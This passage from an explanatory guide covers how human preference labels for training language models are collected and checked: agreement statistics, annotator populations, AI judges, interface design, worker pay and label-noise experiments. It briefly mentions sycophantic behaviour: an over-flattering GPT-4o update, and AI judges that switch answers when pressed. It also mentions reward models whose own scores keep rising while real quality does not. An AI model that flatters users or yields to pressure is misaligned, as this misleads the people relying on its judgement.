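The main result is a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which the team credits to discussion combined with filtering for strong confidence. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement. It may have helped the confident researchers, whose agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, that rise could be chance. The filter also discarded more than four-fifths of the comparisons.

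Testing against people outside the conversation was a good decision. Gooding and colleagues mention that in OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement reached 95% when annotators discussed a comparison. But people who have just talked something over tend to agree whether or not they are right. Some of the safety researchers' disagreements were misreadings, which a conversation can fix, but others were about whether a technique would work, which an hour's talk won't settle.

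This kind of care takes a lot of time. Each group of five prompts took every researcher 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or about 90 hours for the whole project. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, so each pair took roughly an hour of a specialist's time.

### Which population the annotators come from

For questions of taste or values, annotators' knowledge matters less than whom they represent. The largest early study of this was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, and recorded their preferences in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers concentrated on contested subjects, where they expected people to differ, and found that the ranking of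 the models depended on who was asked.

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, which makes the conversations realistic but harder to compare. If one group rates a model lower than another group does, the two groups may have different tastes, or the first may have asked about harder things.

*Community Alignment* (2025) dealt with candidate answers that are too similar to reveal how annotators' preferences differ. In a study of 15,000 people from five countries, preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad against their parents' wishes, and both answers advise them to put their career first. Even if a third of a representative panel would have given the opposite advice, the developer won't find out, because the annotators couldn't choose it. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write sets of deliberately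 different answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them. Methods for learning varied preferences worked significantly better with these answers. A team that recruits a diverse panel should check that its candidate answers are diverse too.

### What users reveal

Users can judge answers to their own questions, which they worded themselves, without being paid, but few do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback annoy people. Those who do respond may not be typical. They also tend to respond as soon as they have read the answer, before testing it, so a pleasant wrong answer can earn a thumbs-up. The best-known case of user approval misleading a developer is OpenAI's over-flattering GPT-4o update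 of 2025.

Chang and colleagues tried to learn which answers people prefer from how they naturally behave while using a chatbot. Fifty-nine crowd workers chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked chatbots questions, while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 tasks, they saw two models' answers side by side and chose one. Reward models that used only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, which is close to guessing, probably because widely used models rarely make mistakes that a newcomer to the subject would notice. A classifier that also used the mouse and eye data reached 64%.

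Mouse data contributed more than eye-tracking data, except with short answers, which people can read without scrolling. Mouse data is also convenient to collect, since any website can record it. Training eight language models with DPO, using the classifier's predictions as labels, raised answer quality by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.12 when the labels came from a reward model that used only the text.

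The 64% is probably too high. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features by training on all the data, including comparisons they later used as tests, so the choice of features already reflected some of the test answers. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task and rate every reply, which most people asking an everyday question would not do. Time spent on an answer is also ambiguous, because people linger over text that confuses them as well as text that interests them. A model trained on such signals might learn to hold people's attention rather than to be useful.

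### AI assistance and AI judges

AI can help annotators or replace them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, training OpenAI's CriticGPT to write criticisms of computer code. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. But the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This arrangement works as long as people keep checking the model's output, which is harder to keep doing as the model improves.

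A Chinese company, Skywork AI, used a small amount of human work to steer AI judges through a very large dataset. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from 40 million comparisons, mostly gathered from public datasets:

1. Annotators checked a small and varied set of comparisons. The team kept these labels for testing.
2. AI judges labelled more comparisons, with similar human-checked ones in the prompt as examples, and a reward model learned from the results.
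3. The team tested that reward model on the human labels, then searched the unlabelled data for comparisons like the ones it had got wrong. A wrong answer brought in up to eight similar comparisons, a right answer given with 60% probability brought in four, and one given with 90% brought in one.
4. They repeated this eight times, which produced about a million comparisons.

After that, reward models and AI judges sorted through the rest without any human labelling, and 26 million comparisons ended up in the training data. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model beat every existing open reward model, including some with 70 billion parameters, on all seven benchmarks the team tried. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure and found that the human labels and the detailed annotation protocol both mattered.

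The automatic stage has a weakness. The team kept an existing label without further review whenever the reward model's prediction matched it with high confidence. If the annotators and the reward model shared an early bias, such as a preference for tidy formatting, the procedure would have carried that bias into millions of comparisons that no person read.

TASTE tests whether AI can replace specialists outright. It uses the safety researchers' clearest judgements, 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, and most others were close to chance, including some that lead on general benchmarks.

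Even the 60% is doubtful. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed once per pair, there would be about an even chance of at least one scoring that high. But Fable 5's score rose steadily from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which guessing wouldn't explain.

Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Models seemed to favour whichever proposal addressed the question more directly, although the guidelines told them not to focus on that. When the team hid the question, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs.

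Newer models have not closed the gap. In the newsletter issue *AI #195*, Zvi reports that once a shortcut is removed, scores have been falling over time and are now below chance, especially for OpenAI's models. He suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research from the people who wrote the labels. That is a fair objection to a benchmark in which each label is one person's opinion, but it doesn't help a developer who wants an AI judge to stand in for those people.

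### Laying out the task

Lambert calls designing the annotation interface more of an art than a science, because there has been little study of how small changes to it affect people's choices. Evidence supports only some of the usual design decisions, and the others are made out of habit.

| Decision | Usual or suggested practice | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | Random order, or both orders for an AI judge | Large order effects in AI judges, and signs that people read the two sides differently |
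| Who judges a prompt | Its author in a live conversation, otherwise anyone | Convenience |
| Outside sources | A search engine for factual claims | One successful protocol, tested as a whole |
| Time per task | A target set by the employer | Habit; workers complain, but there is no controlled test |
| Declining to judge | A tie button, a confidence question or neither | One small study of confidence |
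| Where the answers come from | The model in training | Some experiments and much practical experience |
| Screen design | Whatever the supplier's software offers | One pilot with an unclear result |

The order in which options appear strongly affects AI judges. In TASTE, swapping two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose a judge gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If asked only once, the judge picks whichever proposal comes first. Averaging its answers from both orders gives 57.5% for A, which should count as a weak preference. It is harder to ask people twice. Chang and colleagues found that their workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one and looked at different parts of each, though they didn't show that this changed anyone's choice. Randomizing the order requires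 no extra judgments and stops such an effect from consistently favouring one model, but it leaves the individual labels noisier.

Whether people should judge answers to their own prompts is an open question, which Lambert traces to John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The person who wrote the prompt knows what it was for, but an answer can also flatter them. Someone who writes "I think my landlord is breaking the law" may prefer the answer that agrees, where a stranger would look at the tenancy rules. In conversations with several turns, there is little choice but to have the writer judge, because they have to pick an answer before writing the next message. For single prompts, a developer could, at low cost, have both the writer and a stranger judge the same few hundred pairs of answers and see whether writers favour agreement more often.

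Skywork's protocol requires annotators to check facts with a search engine and to have an AI model run any code whose correctness is in question. They may also consult AI assistants, but must make the final decision themselves. These checks help only if annotators have time to do them as well as read the two answers.

A tie button records that two answers seem equally good, which is different from not knowing which is better. The TASTE results support asking annotators how confident they are, since preferences that researchers held with weak or medium confidence agreed with other people's no better than chance. But the researchers gave one confidence level for a whole set of proposals, and they were specialists who knew the limits of their field. A contractor who worries about looking slow or incompetent may always tick "strong". If annotators can decline to judge without penalty, they may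 decline whatever takes effort, and the dataset will end up short of difficult questions.

The answers that annotators compare should come from the model in training, or a closely related one, because a reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training data. Lambert cites research supporting this but says the need isn't well documented, and some of the evidence is indirect, such as the repeated rounds of collection behind early Claude models and Llama 2. Comparisons go out of date as the model improves, so a team has to collect them during training. It can stockpile demonstrations in advance because they don't go out of date.

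### An interface experiment

Gooding and colleagues at Google ran one of the few direct studies of screen design. Six in-house annotators had spent at least six months choosing the best of five summaries. The researchers asked them what was wrong with the software, then built a version with more readable text and a highlighting tool. Clicking a word highlighted it throughout the article and the summaries, so annotators could quickly see which summaries mentioned, for example, a particular person.

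Agreement fell from an average of 0.59 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The new screen may not have caused the drop, because the task changed too. Annotators now ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked, which is harder than picking one, and they were new to the software. By the last 100 items, agreement had recovered to 0.52. Keeping the old task and changing only the screen would have shown the screen's effect more clearly.

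All six annotators told the researchers that highlighting was helpful, yet one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. The researchers suspected that people praise a tool when their employer asks about it, so what annotators do is better evidence than what they say. The software also recorded how often annotators changed their first choice, which was related to how much they agreed with each other. A developer could use such records to find difficult comparisons without asking annotators how confident they feel.

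### When people know they are training an AI

Annotators know what their labels are for, and this may change how they label. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told 110 people that their decisions would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and did not tell 103 others this. Those training the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3, giving up their own money. The two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 to $6.

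A second experiment found the same behaviour in people who knew they would never meet the AI, which suggests they were not only trying to get better pay from a fairer AI later. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five experiments, found that people kept rejecting unfair offers when they came back, even after being told that their choices would no longer train an AI.

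Playing the ultimatum game is very different from comparing two answers about tenancy law, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, annotators will tend to choose the answer they think an AI ought to give, while users will choose the one they enjoy. An annotator might mark down flattery on principle but prefer a flattering chatbot for personal use. This is useful if the developer wants considered judgements about how a system should behave, but it introduces error if the labels are supposed to predict what people like. Hiding the purpose from paid annotators would be difficult and arguably dishonest, so the practical remedy is to compare their labels with what users choose.

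### Collecting in batches

Developers rarely get the guidelines, software and training right the first time, so they buy labels in batches and revise as they go. Lambert describes a six-week contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries. At his prices of $1 to $10 each, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons.

Before annotation begins, the buyer and supplier agree on detailed instructions. A pilot of a few dozen prompts is worth running at this point, since a misreading caught this early wastes almost no work. In the first weeks of delivery, the team calibrates by reading the labels, correcting misunderstandings and tightening the guidelines, and it expects to discard more of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model, and the improved model can supply the answers for the next batch. Meta went through 14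 such stages for Llama 2.

Data collection often goes less smoothly. If annotators misread the instruction about length in the first week, and the team needs three weeks to train on the data and notice, half the contract has gone by then. Lambert therefore stresses having the training software and the tests ready before the first delivery. The team may not be able to pause the work, because suppliers schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead. In the last weeks, teams doing this for the first time can still be paying for comparisons of answers from a model they don't trust. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data is probably never used in a final model.

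### Pay, time pressure and contractors who use AI

All of this assumes that annotators have the time and will to do the job properly. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, written with the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents were paid for waiting. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week makes less than $12 an hour.

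Among workers with a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A union has reasons to publicise complaints, unhappy workers may be more likely to answer its survey, and not all respondents label chatbot answers. Still, too little time or training would make labels less accurate. A specialist protocol that requires a web search is of little use if annotators have only two minutes for the task. Gooding and colleagues paid their annotators by the day, however much they completed, to encourage careful judgement. This is a sensible precaution, but their study had no group paid per task for comparison.

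Some contractors save time by getting a chatbot to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that companies supplying OpenAI had dismissed several people for this. One contractor told him it happens "all the time". Another, who had lost the job, said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Contractors who review others' work look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which their instructions call unreliable, or to tell a contractor which signs they noticed.

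Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who pays no attention and chooses at random, or deliberately picks the worst answer. Suppose 80% of conscientious annotators prefer answer A to B, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a score gap of 1.39. If one annotator in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 77% and the gap to 1.21. If that one in ten always picks the answer they think is worse, A's share falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. Deliberate sabotage therefore lowers A's share by twice as much as inattention, but in both cases the reward model still learns to score A above B, by a smaller margin.

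Copying from a chatbot is more dangerous because its mistakes aren't random. If the chatbot favours long answers, every contractor who relies on it will share that bias, and the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher. The developer has also paid a person's rate for labels that an AI judge could have produced far more cheaply. Skywork's annotators used AI openly, under rules that made them responsible for the decision, and the team knew which labels had come from people. When contractors use a chatbot secretly, the developer doesn't know which labels came from people. Labels from the same chatbot also tend to agree with one another, which can make a batch look more reliable than honest work would.

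## Checking the labels before training on them

Labels can reflect careless clicks, misread instructions, differences of taste and mistakes that nearly every annotator makes. These problems need different remedies, and a developer can't tell them apart from one label per comparison. Most checks therefore involve asking several people the same question, or asking one person twice.

### How much annotators agree

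The simplest check is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, compares it with the agreement the two would reach if each used every label as often as before but assigned it without reading the answers:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two pairs of annotators each label 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

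| Labels | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | They differ | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Mostly safe | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

When each annotator calls half the answers safe, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. When each calls 90% of them safe, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The pair with 90% overall agreement agreed less often on which answers were unsafe, which is what matters for a safety project. They agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsafe, while the other pair agreed on 40 of 60.

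For comparisons shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is twice the agreement minus 1. Ignoring ties, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Gwet's AC1, which some researchers prefer when one label is rare, estimates chance agreement differently. It gives 0.88 for the mostly safe case, twice the kappa for the same 100 answers. A coefficient is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how often annotators used each label.

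These statistics correct for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes, so they measure reliability, not validity. If two annotators both label an answer unsafe exactly when it mentions a medicine, their kappa is 1, even though they mislabel every safe answer that mentions one.

### Asking the same person twice

Agreement between people also doesn't show whether any of them would give the same label again. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check this before deciding how to combine labels. The argument draws on survey research, where Converse reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Later researchers explained that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

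Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the label | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | The same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
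| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | An answer that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | An answer that gets similar scores on different days | Train on it |

The examples with two or three scores come from PRISM, the dataset of live conversations from 75 countries. In each example, one person gave all the scores. In the greeting example, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

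The researchers found 136 cases in PRISM where the same person's ratings for nearly identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. In about half of these, the chatbot's answers were different, which is a good reason to give different scores. Another 44 were exact repeats, with the same prompt, answer and model, yet their scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 of these repeats as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

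The researchers kept only repeats with large gaps, so these 44 cases can't show how common such gaps are. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference, and they put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk among the non-attitudes. But the person who scored "Hi there!" three ways may not have been paying attention. The difference matters for the rest of that person's ratings, because someone with no opinion about greetings may still judge medical answers carefully, while someone who isn't reading probably doesn't.

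The rewording check used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people scored 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that, in their view, asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version.

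A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators might reasonably disagree. For example, one pair was about finding weaknesses in software. One prompt asked how a security researcher would do this "without exploiting them", and the other asked for "detailed steps".

### The prompts that changed sides

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts.

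PluriHarms defines inconsistency differently because it contains no exact repeats. It takes the variation in each person's scores among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divides it by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. But Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from innocent to dangerous, so someone who carefully separates the harmless privacy prompts from the dangerous ones looks inconsistent by this measure, while someone who gives them all an 80 looks consistent.

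The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconstruct. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the five came from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Li and colleagues had also deliberately picked borderline prompts, where a slight shift in opinion can flip a majority, so the verdict would probably change less often on ordinary prompts.

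Annotators who were more consistent gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable labels make content look safer than it is, as well as adding noise. They may be right, but scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary, so harsh annotators will tend to look consistent whatever the reason for their harshness. The team didn't test whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves a trained model, and they call this an open question.

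### Objections to checking for genuine preferences

One objection is that statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability can already account for unstable labels. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a noise term treats all unstable labels alike, when those that reflect no actual view should be removed and those that depend on the question's wording call for a better question. This is a good reason to look for the causes of instability. Their other argument, that the noise skews towards permissiveness, is weaker because it relies on the doubtful measure of consistency.

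Another objection is that errors average out over thousands of labels. Random errors do, but errors caused by a task's wording or layout don't, because they push many annotators in the same direction. The researchers also argue that inattention isn't the full explanation, because annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and how inconsistent they are varies with the content. They don't accept that automatic checks will make human feedback less important, because people's judgements still decide what counts as safe or acceptable. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in commercial datasets or how much they harm models.

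Cost is the most practical objection to repeating items. Repeating every item would double the bill, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that annotators don't remember their first answer. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty are enough to identify someone who picks between two answers at random, because that person will make the same choice only about ten times. But 20 repeats are too few to rank careful annotators, because someone who makes the same choice 80% of the time in the long run will usually match between 13 and 19 times out of 20.

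Annotators can also have a clear preference even when their repeat rate is low. If an annotator picks the same favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, two attempts will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated their choices at this same rate. Such labels are noisy, but with enough of them a reward model can still learn which answer people tend to prefer.

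### Swapping people's choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested annotators with a method from psychology experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap what a person has chosen and see whether the person notices. In those psychology experiments, people who had chosen between two photographs of faces noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Fifty crowd workers each judged 20 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data. After half of their choices, a new page showed one answer as the one they had picked as better and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. The workers raised no objection to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

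Wu argues that the preferences used in RLHF depend partly on how researchers ask for them. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because choosing between two answers on a screen is a different task from recognising one of them later from memory. The new page showed only one answer, without its "A" or "B" label. A person can have good reasons for a choice and still fail to recognise the text a moment later.

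The explanations support this reading:

| Response to a swapped answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that it wasn't their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted their original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

In 62% of cases where people didn't object and gave a traceable reason, the reason fitted the answer they had actually chosen. Language models sorted most of the reasons, so the shares are approximate. Even so, many participants apparently remembered what they had liked about an answer without realising that it was no longer in front of them.

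A direct test would show people the same pair again and count how often they changed their minds, but Wu left this for future work. Participants' first choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, not much better than guessing. This suggests that many of the pairs were close, but because it compares different people, it can't show that any one of them was inconsistent. Annotation software also normally records a choice when the person clicks, so failing to notice a later swap doesn't change the label.

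The study casts more doubt on written explanations. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Developers sometimes ask annotators to explain their choices to make sure they have thought about them, but an annotator may have made up a fluent explanation after choosing.

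Wu also tried a version of the experiment on 15 language models acting as AI judges and found a different weakness from the one in people. When Wu calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, nine of the models almost always detected the error, partly because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. But when Wu said the other answer was much better and suggested they reconsider, the typical model switched to that answer 91% of the time.

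### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To see how much bad labels matter, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons, then trained reward models on the full set. Wu tested the models on comparisons with their original labels, recording accuracy (how often the preferred answer scored higher) and the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores.

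For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong; for one with 2 billion, it took 33%. Accuracy barely changed, with the smaller model losing 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. Its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

Swapped labels can shrink a score gap without reversing it, as can contractors who deliberately pick the worse answer. If 90% of annotators prefer answer A to B, randomly swapping 20% of the labels cuts the gap from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change.

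Reward model benchmarks that report only accuracy will therefore miss much of the damage from bad labels. But halving the gap between scores doesn't make the reward model half as useful. Best-of-n depends only on which answer scores highest, so it works equally well if every gap shrinks by the same proportion.

Wrong labels are harmful mainly when they change the order of the answers, which is most likely when annotators are nearly evenly split. Wu found that swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. A developer who can check only some of the labels therefore has reason to start with the close comparisons.

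Wu also used the damaged reward models for best-of-n, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection helped, and with 50% swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, not with human ratings. Those labels were already noisy, since Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time.

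### Telling mistakes from disagreement

Randomly swapped labels are deliberate mistakes, but a label that differs from the majority's may be neither random nor wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs.

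A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement was low, with weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" counts 16 times as much as one between neighbouring points.

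The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted what might have divided people. Several causes could apply to one pair:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
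| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not annotators' mistakes. The table supports this, with two reservations. First, the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators, and a difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's vote. Second, errors are fairly common. When an answer contains a false statement and only some annotators notice it, the others have made a mistake that someone should correct.

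Showing annotators the same comparisons again can help separate these cases. If they change their choices, the two responses may be very close or the annotators may not be reading carefully. If they stick to their choices but disagree with each other, they probably have different tastes, know different facts or understand the guidelines differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeats won't reveal differences in interpretation. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will choose consistently, so the developer has to ask annotators how they understood the guidelines. Sometimes the guidelines are at fault, for example when their principles conflict and the annotator has to decide between them.

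Annotators' backgrounds also affect the scores they give, though less than the content does. In PluriHarms, people who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm scores, and people who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The prompts were written to vary widely in harmfulness, so they were bound to explain more of the variation than the traits did. Some differences depended on both the annotator and the prompt, as people's backgrounds affected how much weight they gave to harm to children.

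### What a majority vote throws away

Developers often reduce several labels to the majority's choice. Suppose five people compare a 53-word answer about jewellery with a 356-word one, and three prefer the short answer. Developers then record a win for the short answer, as if all five had preferred it, so the training data doesn't show how large the minority was or that some users may want more detail.

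Zhang and colleagues found the effect of this in trained reward models. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most of them called the pair a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for a clear win than for a tie. A language model trained with this reward model would therefore learn to satisfy one side of the disagreement.

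Training reward models on all the labels did not make them better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, although in principle a three-to-two split should produce only a small gap between the scores. A single score per answer also can't distinguish indifference from an even split, since both call for a gap of zero.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict the spread of scores for each answer as well as the average. They assume an annotator will call a pair a tie if their two scores are within half a point of each other, and will have a strong preference if the scores are at least 1.5 points apart. Suppose answers A and B have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 across annotators, the model predicts that 79% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20%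 will call it a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between A and B.

Given one contested pair and one that annotators agreed on, the new model identified the contested pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models trained on majority labels did so 46% and 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The new model predicted which answer people chose as well as the ordinary models did. It still misidentifies the contested pair about four times in ten, so it can't yet replace asking several people about the most important comparisons.

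A developer who finds a contested pair can leave it out, ask for a clearer prompt or train the model to ask the user what they want. The choice should depend on the cause of the disagreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend using established annotation methods to reduce the noise in disagreements and keeping the disagreements that remain for training and testing. Automatically dropping every contested pair removes honest differences along with the errors.

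### Errors that confident answers hide

Shared bias is harder to find, because annotators who are all swayed in the same way will agree with each other and with themselves. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative or a cautious style, then had crowd workers check the answers for several kinds of error. The workers' instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves:

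| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported errors in more than half as many cautious answers as the researchers did, but in less than a tenth as many assertive answers. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But as the tone became more assertive, the crowd workers reported errors in a smaller share of answers while the researchers reported them in a larger share, which is hard to explain by chance or a few mistaken judgments.

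In an earlier round of the same study, the crowd workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. A developer who checked only agreement would have accepted labels that missed most of the errors.

Combining the labels may have made this worse. Hosking and colleagues generally collected four judgements per answer and took the most common one. Suppose each person independently spots a real error 30% of the time. The combined label would then record about 22% of the errors, counting ties as half, even though 76% would be spotted by at least one of the four people. Majority voting makes sense for questions of taste, but for factual errors it's better to have someone check whenever even one annotator reports a problem.

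Separate questions don't fully solve the problem either. The team mixed in answers to other prompts, which should score badly for relevance but not for factual accuracy. Annotators marked them down for both, probably because a bad first impression influenced their later judgements. One remedy is to plant answers with known errors in each batch, some written confidently and some cautiously, and compare how often annotators catch the errors in each kind.

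### Searching for biases nobody suspected

Hosking and colleagues had to suspect that tone mattered before they could test it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, look for such influences without choosing them in advance. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
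2. Show a language model examples of each feature and have it write a short description, such as "uses emojis". Test the description on other pairs, and drop the feature if it doesn't fit them.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Applying the method to seven public datasets revealed very different preferences. LMArena, in the table below, is a website where the public votes between two models' answers.

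| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | -31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | -14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | -14 |
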